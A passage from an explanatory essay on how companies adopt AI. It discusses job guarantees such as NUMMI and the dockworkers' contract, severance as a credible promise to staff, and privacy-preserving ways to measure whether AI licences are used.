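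NUMMI had also introduced Toyota's production methods, careful hiring and a lot of training, so the guarantee doesn't fully explain the plant's results. The guarantee also could last only as long as the plant, which closed in 2010 after General Motors withdrew and Toyota decided to leave too.

American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have a more recent guarantee. In February 2025, members of their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, ratified a six-year contract that bars full automation and ties some other new technology to staffing. Employers have good reason to honour it because the union can close half the country's ports, a power that twelve people extracting information from documents don't have.

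A company without a union can still back its promise with severance pay. The expert in the earlier example thinks that helping would raise her chance of losing $60,000 by 20 percentage points. If her contract guaranteed her $45,000 in severance, dismissal would cost her only $15,000, and the expected cost of helping would fall from $12,000 to $3,000. The guarantee is cheap only for a company that intends to keep her, so either an offer or a refusal would give her evidence of the company's intentions.

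Leaders may be unable to predict how many people they will need in three years, especially as AI models keep improving, but they can limit a guarantee to two years or to one project instead of making vague promises. A more serious problem is that a guarantee protects only people who already have a job. Token Runner quotes the October report's admission that, of Anthropic's own measures to protect its staff, "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires". A company that promises to keep everyone may hire even fewer beginners, or cut contractors first, so its staff might cooperate happily while people outside the company miss out on work.

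### Finding out whether anyone uses the licences

Suppose a company pays $30 a month for each of 300 AI licences, or $108,000 a year, and wants to know whether people use them. It could rank all 300 employees by use, or report figures for each team without naming anyone.

| What the company wants to know | Ranking with names | Team figures without names |
|---|---|---|
| How many licences are idle | Yes | Yes, if it counts active licences as well as total use |
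| Who might need help | Who uses AI least, but not why | Only which teams to ask |
| Whether AI improves the work | No | No |
| Likely side effects | Pointless use, and fear of coming last | Pressure within teams, and guesses about who is idle |

A team's total number of sessions doesn't show how many people use the tool. If a team of ten starts 200 sessions a month, each person may have started 20, or one person may have started them all. Counting active licences distinguishes the two cases without identifying anyone. If 120 of the 300 licences were idle, the company could save $43,200 a year by cancelling them. To decide which ones to cancel, it could have the software email inactive users to ask whether they still wanted access, without sending their names to a manager.

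Team figures can still reveal how much one person uses AI. If one member of a team of 12 goes on leave and the monthly total drops from 240 sessions to 210, her manager can guess that she usually accounts for about 30. Quarterly figures for groups of at least 20 would make this harder. A manager whose team has a low total might also ask everyone to show their screens, so sending the figures only to whoever buys the software would be safer.

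The company could write a policy that limits use of the data to decisions about licences and sets a date for deleting it. Before buying another tool, it could also ask staff why they don't use this one. Perhaps the tool is poor, or is of little use in the 120 people's jobs. The company could then spend part of the $43,200 on training or software that employees choose, which would give them a reason to answer honestly.

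The company should also promise that its AI usage figures won't affect layoffs. Without that promise, any amount of AI use is risky for an employee, because a manager could read low use as resistance to AI and high use as evidence that AI can do most of the job.

If leaders rank workers by how much they use AI, they may not find the skilled users whose methods others could copy. The heaviest users may be the ones sending seven-page instructions to the IT team. The partners at Mark's law firm noticed him because his letters were good. They could have offered to pay him for his prompts, or promised that he would keep his advantage over his colleagues if he shared them.
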